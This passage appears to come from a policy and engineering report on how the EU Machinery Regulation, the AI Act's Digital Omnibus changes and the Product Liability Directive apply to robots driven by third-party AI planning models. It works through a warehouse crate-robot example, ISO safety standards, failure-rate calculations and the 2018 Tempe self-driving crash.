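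The supplier of such an arm has to meet the essential requirements relevant at that stage, carry out a risk assessment and keep a technical file. It must also give the buyer a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. The declaration lists the requirements the arm already fulfills and states that nobody may put the arm into service until the finished machine complies. The instructions explain how to build the arm in safely.

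The arrangement for partly completed machinery would be useful for AI models, but a model supplied through an API almost certainly doesn't qualify. The Regulation describes machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, and partly completed machinery as an assembly that isn't machinery yet. It explicitly mentions software where it covers it, as in the definition of a safety component. A general model also isn't intended only for machines, since the same model may write emails. With an API, the provider supplies answers but keeps the model.

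The last two objections don't apply to a downloadable model made only for robots, such as Google DeepMind's On-Device 2, but such a model still isn't an assembly in any normal sense.

If a planner did count, its provider would have to do the following:

- assess the risks of using the model in machinery
- state which essential requirements it meets
- give integrators assembly instructions, for example on the camera views the planner needs, its slowest response time and the checks that must run before a gripper opens
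- keep a technical file for ten years and show it to authorities on request
- correct or withdraw a non-compliant model, and report safety risks to the authorities

Even then, the integrator would have no right to the technical file and might not see the provider's test results, but it would get a signed statement of what the provider had checked. The Regulation currently requires the supplier of a bare robot arm to give the integrator two safety documents, but requires none from the supplier of the model that determines where the arm puts a 20-kilogram crate.

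### Changes after the sale

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine becomes its manufacturer and has to assess and declare its conformity again. If the change affects only one machine in a larger installation, these duties cover only that machine. Consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

A physical or digital change is substantial if the original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires further protection. The last condition covers only guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, and measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

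| Change to the crate robot | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The operator installs an update that the integrator planned | No |
| The operator doubles the driving speed, which requires a new laser scanner connected to the safety controller | Yes |
| A later integrator fits a taller mast, which requires a wider base | Yes |
| The operator switches to a cheaper planner that places crates less accurately | Only if the change makes protection of this kind necessary |

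The last row shows a weakness. A worse planner could make the robot far more dangerous, but the remedy might be more training data or a different prompt. Neither is a guard or a protective device, so the operator could argue that it hadn't become the manufacturer. That argument is weaker if making the robot safe would require a new overhang sensor that can stop the gripper from opening.

The third condition also makes a model provider unlikely to become the manufacturer of every robot whose cloud model it updates. As under the AI Act, the integrator can describe expected updates in advance so they count as planned. But the integrator remains responsible for updates it doesn't control, so it should test each one before the robots use it.

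Importers and distributors face a lower threshold for taking on the manufacturer's duties. They need only sell a machine under their own name or modify it in a way that might affect compliance. A European distributor that connects foreign robots to a different planner before reselling them could therefore become the manufacturer, even if the change isn't substantial.

### The move to Section B of the AI Act

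Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so high-risk AI in machines would have had to meet both laws in full. The Digital Omnibus moved it to Section B. For AI that is high-risk under the product test, only these parts of the AI Act now apply directly:

- Article 6(1), which contains the test itself
- Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review

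The articles on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under an authority's supervision, will apply once machinery law contains the AI requirements.

The European Parliament and Council didn't intend to drop the remaining requirements. They instructed the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers from the legislators. These must apply by August 2, 2028, and must reflect the following parts of the AI Act:

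| Part of the AI Act | Subject |
|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Article 17 | Quality management |
| Article 19 | Keeping logs |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents |

The list does not include Article 25, which requires companies in the supply chain to help each other comply, or Article 26, which covers the duties of businesses that use high-risk systems.

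The requirements will cover fewer robots than the list suggests. AI in a machine is high-risk only if machinery law requires an outside assessment, and for built-in AI that mostly depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is undefined. If a fixed vision model that stops a robot when it detects people doesn't need assessment by a notified body, it probably isn't high-risk, and the new AI requirements won't apply to it.

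Until the Commission publishes references to AI standards for machinery, a manufacturer can use the AI standards under the AI Act to show that it complies. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime. To limit liability, they also advise taking account of the state of science and technology.

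### What robot makers can still demand from model providers

The move leaves makers of high-risk machines without the right to help from suppliers that the AI Act provides. From August 2028, for instance, a company that uses a rented model in such a machine will need proof from the provider that the model was trained on suitable data, but neither law requires the provider to sign an agreement to supply that proof.

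The Commission probably can't fix this in the delegated acts. It has the power to add health and safety requirements for AI systems in machines, and a duty on a separate company to cooperate is a different kind of rule. The Omnibus's demand that protection be "consistent" with the AI Act also seems too weak a basis for a new duty on model providers, even if manufacturers can't get the evidence they need. The Commission could, however, require manufacturers to keep specific evidence about the models they buy, so that robot makers would have to choose providers that supply it.

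The integrator of the crate robot probably loses little. Its planner has fixed weights and no safety function, so it probably wouldn't have been high-risk under the old arrangement either, and Article 25(4) wouldn't have applied. Companies that use AI for safety functions lose the most, and they also have the greatest need for a provider's test results.

Some robot makers keep the claim. The Omnibus limits the AI Act only for AI that is high-risk under the product test, whereas a care robot that recognizes emotions from a person's voice is high-risk because of its use. Home robots that the Machinery Regulation excludes as household appliances may come under a law that is still in Section A, such as radio equipment law, but their AI would still have to meet the rest of the product test to be high-risk.

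All robot makers can still request information about general-purpose models under Article 53 of the AI Act, and can ask further questions of providers that signed the code of practice. But Article 53 does not give them a right to access models for testing or to get help with a conformity assessment.

The move may also weaken Article 53 slightly. That article requires model providers to give integrators the information they need to meet their duties under the AI Act, but for machines most of those duties will soon be in another law. A provider could argue that it need not supply information that only the Machinery Regulation requires. The integrator can reply that Article 53 separately requires the information to give a good understanding of the model's limitations, which surely include a planner's tendency to leave crates over an edge.

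### Arguments over the change

Industry groups wanted one set of rules for each machine. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a trade association's statement on the political agreement in May, welcomes the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimates that this will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to 600,000 euros in the first year. More than 50 associations had signed DIGITALEUROPE's letter calling for changes. Germany pushed hard for the same result, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised company leaders to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket" where possible.

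The case for simplification is reasonable, but 600,000 euros looks like an upper limit on the savings. The AI Act already let manufacturers combine its risk and quality management requirements with those in product law. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had also worked out how a machinery body could check the AI requirements without becoming a full notified body under the AI Act. A company could therefore have used one outside body for both laws. A manufacturer whose AI wasn't high-risk didn't need a second assessment anyway.

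The European consumer organization BEUC opposed the deal. Its director general, Agustin Reyna, quoted by Bracy, said that the Omnibus takes critical AI systems out of the rules, creates "dangerous loopholes" and allows later delegated acts to undermine existing safeguards. His concern about delegated acts may prove wrong for machinery, because the Commission has to keep protection consistent with the AI Act. But the missing duty on suppliers is a loophole that even good delegated acts won't close.

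Occupational safety experts had little time to examine the change. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardization, says in its notice *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the machinery amendment was contentious for a long time and was presented at short notice. KAN doesn't say in the notice whether it considers the result less safe.

When the EU published the Omnibus on July 24, 2026, the Commission still had to write the new requirements. Parliament and Council will have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this period by another two. The Commission would have to adopt the act by early April 2028 to allow for the full period, and manufacturers would then have four months to prepare. In any case, robots sold from January 2027 will spend up to 18 months under the Machinery Regulation without the additional AI requirements.

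### The crate accident under the Regulation

Suppose the integrator first supplied the crate robot in March 2027. After the accident, a market surveillance authority asks for the technical file and looks for a breach.

The most specific rules on falling loads don't quite cover the crate's fall. Under the Regulation, a machine must not drop a piece it is holding, but the robot had already let go of the crate. Lifting machinery must also keep loads from falling unexpectedly and keep gripping devices from dropping them inadvertently, but here the gripper opened on purpose and the crate fell later.

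The general rule that the manufacturer must take precautions against risks from falling objects is a better basis. It would be a poor defense for the integrator to say that the danger came from the shelf after the robot had left, because the robot is intended to put crates on shelves, and a badly placed crate is one of the first hazards a risk assessment should list.

The authority would therefore focus on what the integrator did about that hazard. If the integrator left overhanging crates out of the file, the assessment is incomplete. If it based its estimate of probability on 300 successful test placements, the estimate is weak. If it addressed the risk with a warning sign when an overhang sensor was feasible, it put the measures in the wrong order.

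An integrator with reason to believe that its robots don't comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them, and tell the authorities about the danger. It could start by blocking the upper shelves in software. The authority has no comparable power over the model provider, which supplied no product that the Regulation covers. If five other robot makers use the same planner to stack crates, the authority can act against each maker, but it would have to leave the model to the Commission under the AI Act.

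The authority may also find it hard to establish why the planner chose that position. The Regulation requires safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the records kept for a year, only for software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behavior. That rule doesn't cover a planner with fixed weights and no safety function, so the shelf photograph and the model's reply may be gone unless the integrator chose to save them.

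## Deciding who controls which hazard

A manufacturer's risk assessment under the Machinery Regulation identifies its robot's hazards, but not which of the companies involved is best placed to deal with each one. A practical way to decide is to ask who can detect the hazard, who can prevent it and who can test whether the prevention works. A company that can do all three should take the lead. If no company can, they have to split the work and give each other the missing information.

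For a crate that overhangs a shelf, the answers are roughly these:

| | Model provider | Integrator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Only from the pictures the robot sends | With a depth camera or force sensor near the gripper | By walking down the aisle |
| Prevent | Train the planner to keep a margin from the edge | Keep the gripper shut until the crate is far enough in | Restrict the robot to low shelves, or keep people out |
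| Test | On many shelves in general, but not on this robot | On the finished robot with real crates | On its own shelves with its own loads |

The integrator should lead, because only its equipment can act in the second before the gripper lets go. But a depth camera can't detect how the weight inside a crate is distributed, which affects when the crate tips. A crate 60 cm deep with an evenly spread load tips once more than 30 cm of it hangs over the edge. If heavy parts at the front put the center of mass 15 cm from the front side, it tips at just over 15 cm. The integrator therefore has to measure each crate's balance with a force sensor, or ask the operator what goes into the crates and set the overhang limit for the worst case.

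### Motion hazards and judgement hazards

A *motion hazard* comes from the way a machine moves, such as an arm that swings too fast, grips too hard or hits somebody. A *judgement hazard* comes from a poor choice that the machine carries out with ordinary movements. Examples include the overhanging crate and a robot that obeys an instruction to stack boxes in front of a fire exit.

The difference matters because most safeguards compare a measurement with a limit. Speed, force and distance are easy to measure without understanding the job, but no instrument measures whether a placement was sensible. A force limit for an arm, for example, depends on whether the arm could trap a person's hand against something or would only push the person away, and engineers can test both cases with instruments.

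Some errors of judgement lead to motion hazards that safeguards can still catch. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of research on robot models, explains that a model that misreads an instruction or hallucinates an object could send an arm into a worker's space. A scanner that stops the arm when someone is close works regardless of why the arm was going there. The survey also reports that AI agents can recognize a hazard and still fail to plan around it, a problem that better perception won't fix. A planner with excellent ASIMOV scores for spotting danger could therefore still leave a crate hanging over an edge.

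Integrators can turn some judgement hazards into measurable ones. An overhang becomes a distance in centimeters, an overloaded shelf becomes a weight, and a blocked fire exit becomes a forbidden zone on the robot's map. This is worth doing wherever possible, because the integrator can then control the hazard with equipment it can test instead of relying on the model. It works much better in a warehouse than in a home. If a child asks a home robot for "the blue bottle" and the bottle contains drain cleaner, there is no obvious quantity to limit.

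Motion hazards can also be difficult if the robot has legs. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that conventional machines become safe when the power goes off, but a walking humanoid falls over. The four Siemens engineers put a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, in a 3-by-1.5-meter work cell surrounded by standard safety equipment. If a person crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command by radio. The robot must then balance on the spot until someone resets the system. It is also supposed to stand still if the radio link fails.

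Established methods can rate everything up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller. After that, the stop depends on the robot's balancing software, which has no established failure rate. An integrator that puts a planner on a humanoid therefore can't count on a certified stop, however good its sensors are. It needs help from the maker of the balancing software, which may be another company.

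### Performance levels and the robot standard

Engineers call a measure that brings a machine into a safe state, or keeps it there, a *safety function*. Stopping the arm when someone breaks a light beam is one. The standard ISO 13849 rates safety functions by *performance level*, from a (the weakest) to e (the strongest). Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, a university text, gives the ranges:

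| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone. Level d allows at most one expected dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. The risk assessment determines the level a function needs, based on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The engineer must then show that the finished function reaches that level.

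The rating covers the whole function, from the sensor to the part that stops the motor. An integrator can't buy a level e light curtain, connect it to an ordinary computer and claim level e for the combination. In a Siemens example that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, an emergency-stop button accounts for about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours and the safety controller for another 5. The engineer adds these rates to the rate for the switches that cut the power.

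ISO 10218 applies this system to industrial robots. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for companies that build them into a working application. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of Part 1 divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have moving parts of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 mm per second, and their safety functions generally need level b. All other robots are in Class II, and their safety functions need level d. A robot that lifts 20-kilogram crates is in Class II.

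Part 2 also suggests a level for each safety function in an application. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the defaults as d for a protective stop, such as one triggered by a light curtain, and c for an emergency stop. An integrator may choose another level if it does a more thorough risk assessment.

The 2025 edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the task program and the objects the robot handles. An otherwise harmless arm becomes dangerous if it carries a knife. This supports giving the integrator the lead on most hazards, because neither the arm's maker nor the model provider knows what the robot will be holding.

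The standard covers the crate robot's arm but not the hazards of its mobile base. For those, integrators can look to ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless trucks. The standard is also based on the assumption that the people nearby are working adults, so it doesn't cover robots in homes or shops. The EU listed both parts of the standard as harmonised on September 7, 2026, but under the 2006 Machinery Directive. An integrator selling after January 20, 2027 should check whether the Commission has also listed them under the new Regulation.

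### Why a general model doesn't count as a safety function

Hansen and Xu reported that Google's planner ER 2 can halt a humanoid when a person comes near, but an engineer couldn't count this as a protective stop. Google DeepMind warned that the similar feature in its earlier 1.5 models "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The warning has a technical basis, because the usual methods for showing that a function reaches performance level d don't work on a large neural network.

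Engineers can calculate a switch's failure rate from how many operations it survives in tests. They can specify what ordinary software must do, review the code against that specification and test each part. A general model has no complete specification, and its behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody can check one by one. Testing alone would take far too long, as the calculation below shows.

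The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, such as additional testing, where those standards fall short. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, and some international safety standards forbid AI outright.

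How the integrator uses the model also matters. Usage level D in TR 5469 covers AI that is outside the safety function and can't affect it because the two are sufficiently separate. At this level, existing safety methods apply whatever the AI's class. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. TR 5469 has no recognized solution for a Class III model at level C.

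An integrator would naturally like to put its planner at level D. An assessor could object that a planner which keeps steering the arm toward people makes the protective stop work harder. For switches that wear out, this has a measurable effect. Engineers estimate the average time to a dangerous failure as

MTTF = *B* / (0.1 × *n*)

where *B* is the number of operations after which 10% of the switches have failed dangerously and *n* is the number of operations per year. Suppose *B* is 400,000 and the robot works 4,000 hours a year. With one stop an hour, the result is 1,000 years. With one stop a minute, it is less than 17. The integrator can answer the objection by limiting how often the planner may trigger a stop before the robot shuts down and calls a technician.

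A model can still provide extra protection. Ding and colleagues programmed their humanoid to stop when its onboard laser sensor detected an obstacle, but they left this function out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level or its independence from the rest of the robot. Integrators could treat a planner's people detection the same way, switching it on but choosing every other safeguard as if it didn't exist.

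Google DeepMind compares its own layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The layers work only if they don't all fail in the same situation. If the same model chooses the robot's path and detects people, a dark aisle could cause it to choose an unsafe path and miss a person at the same time.

Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe three ways to build safer systems around AI. A non-AI back-up function can take over when something goes wrong, for example by holding the crate still. A supervisor can keep the AI within known safe limits. If neither is possible, several AI models can vote. Back-up and supervision suit motion hazards well. For many judgement hazards, only voting is possible, and it helps much less if the models share weaknesses. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend using different development teams,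 training data and sensors for each model. Google advises developers to query its planner several times and average the answers when they need precision. This evens out random errors, but if the planner consistently misjudges one kind of shelf edge, the average will be wrong too.

Guidance is still developing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a planned specification with worked examples, was only a committee draft in April 2026.

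### How often safeguards would have to catch a mistake

A calculation shows how far a planner falls short of the reliability that engineers expect of a safeguard. It uses invented inputs because no provider has published the most important number.

Suppose the crate robot carries out *N* = 60 commands an hour, one for each crate, and a fraction *p* = 1 in 1,000 of them is unsafe. That makes 0.06 unsafe commands an hour, or about one every two shifts. Suppose also that the safeguards catch a fraction *c* = 99% of them. The number that gets through is

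*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) = 60 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0006 per hour

or about one every 1,700 hours. This is 600 times the upper limit for a safeguard at performance level d. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by an automation company, mentions an alternative route in the new edition that allows at most 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. Against that limit, the ratio is about 1,350.

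No standard requires the planner to reach level d, because it isn't a safety function. The comparison shows only how much an integrator would be assuming if it relied on the planner as one. It may even make the planner look safer than it is, because a broken light curtain harms nobody until someone walks into the danger area, whereas an unsafe command that gets through has already created a danger.

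The result means that ordinary improvements by the provider won't be enough. With the same safeguards, the planner would have to make fewer than one unsafe choice in 600,000 to get below the limit. To show this with 95% confidence, someone would have to observe 1.8 million commands in a row without an unsafe one, which would take a hundred robots 300 hours each. A large provider with partners could do this, but would have to repeat it for every new version of the model. It is more realistic to expect the provider to measure *p* for common tasks and publish it.

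The integrator could improve the safeguards instead, but they would then have to miss no more than one unsafe command in 60,000. The integrator will rarely be able to show that they meet this limit for judgement hazards. Its best option is usually to remove the possibility of harm, for example by keeping heavy crates off high shelves.

The operator has the most influence over whether an unsafe command injures anyone. If one in 1,000 of the commands that get through leads to an injury, a single robot would injure someone about once every 1.7 million hours. A thousand robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would injure two or three people annually. The one-in-1,000 assumption may be too optimistic for crates. Unlike an arm that swings the wrong way, which is dangerous for a second, a crate left over an edge stays dangerous until someone straightens it, and people may walk under it all day.

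The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Unsafe commands that get through, per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 | 1,700 hours |
| Planner makes one-tenth as many unsafe choices | 0.00006 | 17,000 hours |
| Safeguards catch 90% | 0.006 | 170 hours |
| Ten robots in the warehouse | 0.006 | 170 hours |
| A tenth of unsafe commands are judgement errors that no safeguard catches | 0.0065 | 150 hours |

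The last row is the most important for the crate robot. Safeguards described by a single coverage figure of 99% may catch nearly all bad movements but hardly any bad placements. Perfecting the force and speed limits would then barely help, since 0.006 unsafe commands an hour would still get through. An overhang check that caught 95% of the judgement errors would cut the total to about 0.0008 an hour, so an integrator with money for one more safeguard should spend it on that check.

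Mistakes tend to cluster, but the calculation also assumes they are spread evenly over time. If poor light makes the planner misread a particular shelf, it may do so on every visit, and a camera-based check may fail there too. An integrator should therefore record where each unsafe command happens as well as the total.

### How the car industry divides safety work

Carmakers have long bought safety-relevant parts from companies that don't know which car the part will go into. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a method for this called the *safety element out of context*. The supplier develops the part for an imagined car and writes down all its assumptions about that car. The carmaker then has to verify that those assumptions hold for the real car.

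In a typical case, the supplier of a chip for a braking system might assume that the car's software will react to the chip's fault signal within 10 milliseconds. If the software takes 20, either the carmaker must speed it up or the supplier must show that 20 is also safe.

According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier states how it expects the car to use the part and under what conditions, sets safety requirements, analyzes how the part could fail, and validates that it meets the requirements in the assumed setting. The supplier also writes a safety manual, which the German electrical industry's *Best Practice Guideline* (ZVEI) defines as the constraints and required activities for integrating the part.

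A second document, the *development interface agreement*, applies when the two companies work together directly. It lists each safety task, the company that does it, the people responsible and the documents the companies must exchange. If nobody has agreed to test the brakes with a failing sensor, an empty line in the list shows the gap before anyone drives the car. Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018), from Ford and two German partners, discuss the agreement together with an assessment of whether the supplier can do the safety work.

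The method takes effort even for cars. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), an engineering paper, examines the difficulties of dividing the work among a chipmaker, a parts supplier and a carmaker. But the method makes someone responsible for every assumption, which most robot projects that use another company's model don't do.

### What would carry over to general models

The safety manual would carry over best. A provider can't foresee every robot, but it can describe the conditions under which it tested its planner. For a warehouse planner, the manual might look like this:

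| Assumption the provider could state | How the integrator could verify it |
|---|---|
| Every picture shows the whole shelf edge | Check the camera's view from each position where the robot places crates |
| Equipment independent of the model checks each placement | Send bad coordinates on purpose and see whether the gripper stays shut |
| The robot can safely wait five seconds for an answer | Delay the answers while the robot is holding a crate |
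| Only trained staff give instructions | Have a visitor try to give it one |

Google's developer guide already contains some of what is needed. It advises developers to break complex tasks into steps, and warns that unclear prompts or unfamiliar scenes can cause hallucinations and that complex questions and longer reasoning slow the model down. These tips are useful, but they have no limits that an integrator could check. To serve as an assumption, advice like "use good lighting" would need to become something like "tested above 200 lux."

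The supplier's own safety claim is harder to transfer. A chipmaker promises that its part will meet certain requirements if the assumptions hold. Google makes no such promise for its planner and forbids safety-critical use. In the car industry's terms, it states a single assumption, that the rest of the robot will make everything safe. This is honest about the planner's limits, but it gives the integrator no guarantee to rely on. A provider of a model made only for robots could reasonably do better, for example by promising a maximum rate of bad placements on specified shelves. Such a promise is less likely for a general-purpose model.

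Frequent version changes are another problem. Carmakers use the same chip in a car model for years, and if the chip changes, both the carmaker and the chipmaker have to review their safety documents. A safety manual for a cloud AI model would become obsolete when the version it describes is replaced, possibly within months.

Interface agreements would suit close partners such as Apptronik and Google DeepMind, whose engineers already work together. A provider can't negotiate one with every developer who signs up, but it could publish a standard list of tasks, each marked "provider" or "integrator", and let large customers negotiate changes. The contract would have to make those assignments enforceable. Even without such terms, the list would show small integrators which tasks nobody else was going to do.

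### The Tempe crash

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when two companies' safety systems don't work together. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes, reported on the accident in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

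Uber had developed the driving system and installed it, so it was both provider and integrator. Volvo made the base car, which came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. These worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's system drove. Volvo had enabled Uber to design the car this way.

The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

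Uber didn't fully replace the safety functions it had switched off. Its system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching the classification between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each change it discarded the earlier tracking history, so it never predicted the pedestrian's path correctly. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before responding, as designed. After that second, it still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually instead of braking hard.

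Uber relied on the human operator to brake in an emergency. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. The operator was looking down toward a cell phone for five of the last six seconds and started steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

Volvo later simulated how its own systems would have reacted to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. This is probably a best case, since Volvo ran the test itself and assumed ideal sensors. The car had also approached at 45 miles per hour, slightly above the 43 mile per hour limit of Volvo's pedestrian function. Still, even a much weaker result would have been better than no emergency braking.

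The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by the phone. It listed five contributing factors, which were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, its lack of measures against their growing inattention, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, so its findings don't determine who owed damages.

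Putting the operator first is fair as a description of the final seconds, when an attentive person would probably have had time to react, but it is less helpful as a guide to dividing duties. Uber gave a hazard that a machine could handle in a fraction of a second to a person whose attention was bound to drift on a route they had already driven 73 times. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system was driving, so the incompatibility was evidently solvable.

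An integrator that connects a new planner to a robot it has bought can easily repeat the mistake. The robot may come with a collision stop that interferes with the planner's movements, and disabling the stop may be the quickest way to get a demonstration working. Before disabling it, the integrator should name the function that will replace it and test that function at the same speeds and loads. If the replacement is a person watching a screen, the integrator should assume that the person will sometimes be distracted.

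### Assigning the main hazards

The division below gives the lead on each hazard to the company best able to detect, prevent and test for it. Some devices may need a different split, particularly if the model provider also makes the hardware.

| Hazard | Lead | Provider's part | Integrator's part | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits or crushes someone | Integrator | State that people detection isn't a safeguard | Fit and test independent speed, force and distance limits | Keep safeguards switched on and the area as agreed |
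| Robot drops its load when the power or network fails | Integrator | Report slow responses and outages | Make the gripper hold or set down the load without the model | Report failed connections |
| Humanoid falls during a stop | Integrator, with the maker of the balancing software | Describe what the model does during a stop | Test stops in mid-step and keep people out of falling range | Enforce that distance |
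| Badly placed load | Integrator | Measure and publish placement errors | Check overhang and weight before release | Declare what the crates contain and inspect shelves |
| Robot obeys a dangerous instruction | Integrator | Train the model to refuse or ask, and publish test results | Block forbidden zones and actions, and limit who can give orders | Train staff and control access |
| Toy gives a child dangerous advice | Integrator | Offer filters suited to children and act on reports | Restrict topics and test long conversations | Supervise young children and report problems |
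| New model version behaves differently | Provider for notice, integrator for testing | Give early notice and keep the old version available | Repeat the tests before switching | Install only approved updates |
| Someone switches off a safeguard | Whoever switches it off | Never advise it as a way to improve performance | Make it difficult, and replace any function it removes | Forbid it and check regularly |
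| Supervisor stops paying attention | Operator | None | Design the robot to be safe without constant attention | Limit shifts, rotate staff and monitor alertness |

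## Who pays for an injury under the EU Product Liability Directive

If a crate falls and injures the delivery driver despite all these precautions, the driver can claim compensation without knowing which company had agreed to prevent the fall. In the EU, the main basis for the claim is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive. It imposes strict liability, so the driver must prove that a defective product caused the injury but not that anyone was careless.

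The Directive applies to products first supplied in the EU from December 9, 2026. Products first supplied earlier stay under the 1985 directive. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed it to "after 8 December".

The crate robot, first supplied in March 2027, comes under the new rules, but its planning model may be older. A provider that released the model before the deadline could argue that the model still falls under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. This argument will matter less as providers retire their 2026 models.

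### Which countries have passed their laws

A directive works through national laws, and many of these are late. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and the law applies from December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished their laws. Italy, the Netherlands and Poland then had drafts, France was at an early stage and had published no draft, and Spain had made no known progress. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

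If the accident happens in a country that has missed the deadline, the driver generally can't rely on the Directive itself to sue a private company. Courts there have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the driver may be able to sue the state for the delay. Neither option protects the driver as well as a national law that clearly covers software.

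### Software and digital services as products

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the device, comes through the cloud or is sold as a service. The provider of a cloud planner therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that it never delivered anything.

The Directive also covers *related services*, which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and it counts them as components. The crate robot can't plan without its cloud model, so the model is at least a related service. The model provider might also argue that information isn't a product, and that the planner's answer to a shelf photograph is just information about where to put a crate. But one of the Directive's examples of a related service is live traffic data for a navigation system, which is also information.

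An internet connection doesn't count as a related service, but a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection drops can be defective for that reason.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a university publishes a planner's weights this way and an integrator builds them into a robot, someone injured because of a defect in the planner can sue the integrator but not the university. A company that gives its weights away is harder to classify, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. If the company publishes weights to attract customers for its paid services, it is probably acting commercially.

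### What the driver can claim for

Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

The driver can claim medical costs, lost income and, if national law provides for it, compensation for pain. The directive also covers a crushed phone that the driver uses for both work and private calls, but not a van used only for work or the warehouse's goods in the crate. National law cannot cap the total. An insurer that has already paid the driver may be able to take over the claim, which is probably common with accidents at work.

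Psychological harm matters more for toys. A child who developed a diagnosed disorder after months of talking to a toy bear with a built-in AI model could have a claim, although proving the cause would be hard. A privacy violation alone wouldn't support a claim.

### Whether the robot or the planner was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use, and the safety rules that apply to it.

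The robot would probably fail this test, because people can expect a machine that stacks 20-kilogram crates above an aisle to place them where they won't fall. A warning sign wouldn't help the integrator, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. It also wouldn't matter that no one expected the planner's choice, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

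The planner is a harder case. The driver can hold its provider liable only if a court separately finds the planner defective, and it is unclear what the public can expect from a component it never sees. Suppose the planner leaves one crate in 1,000 over an edge. That would be alarming in a finished robot, but it might be acceptable in a component if the provider publishes the rate and tells integrators to check each placement. If the provider knew the rate and didn't disclose it, integrators couldn't design for it, and a court should be more willing to find the planner defective.

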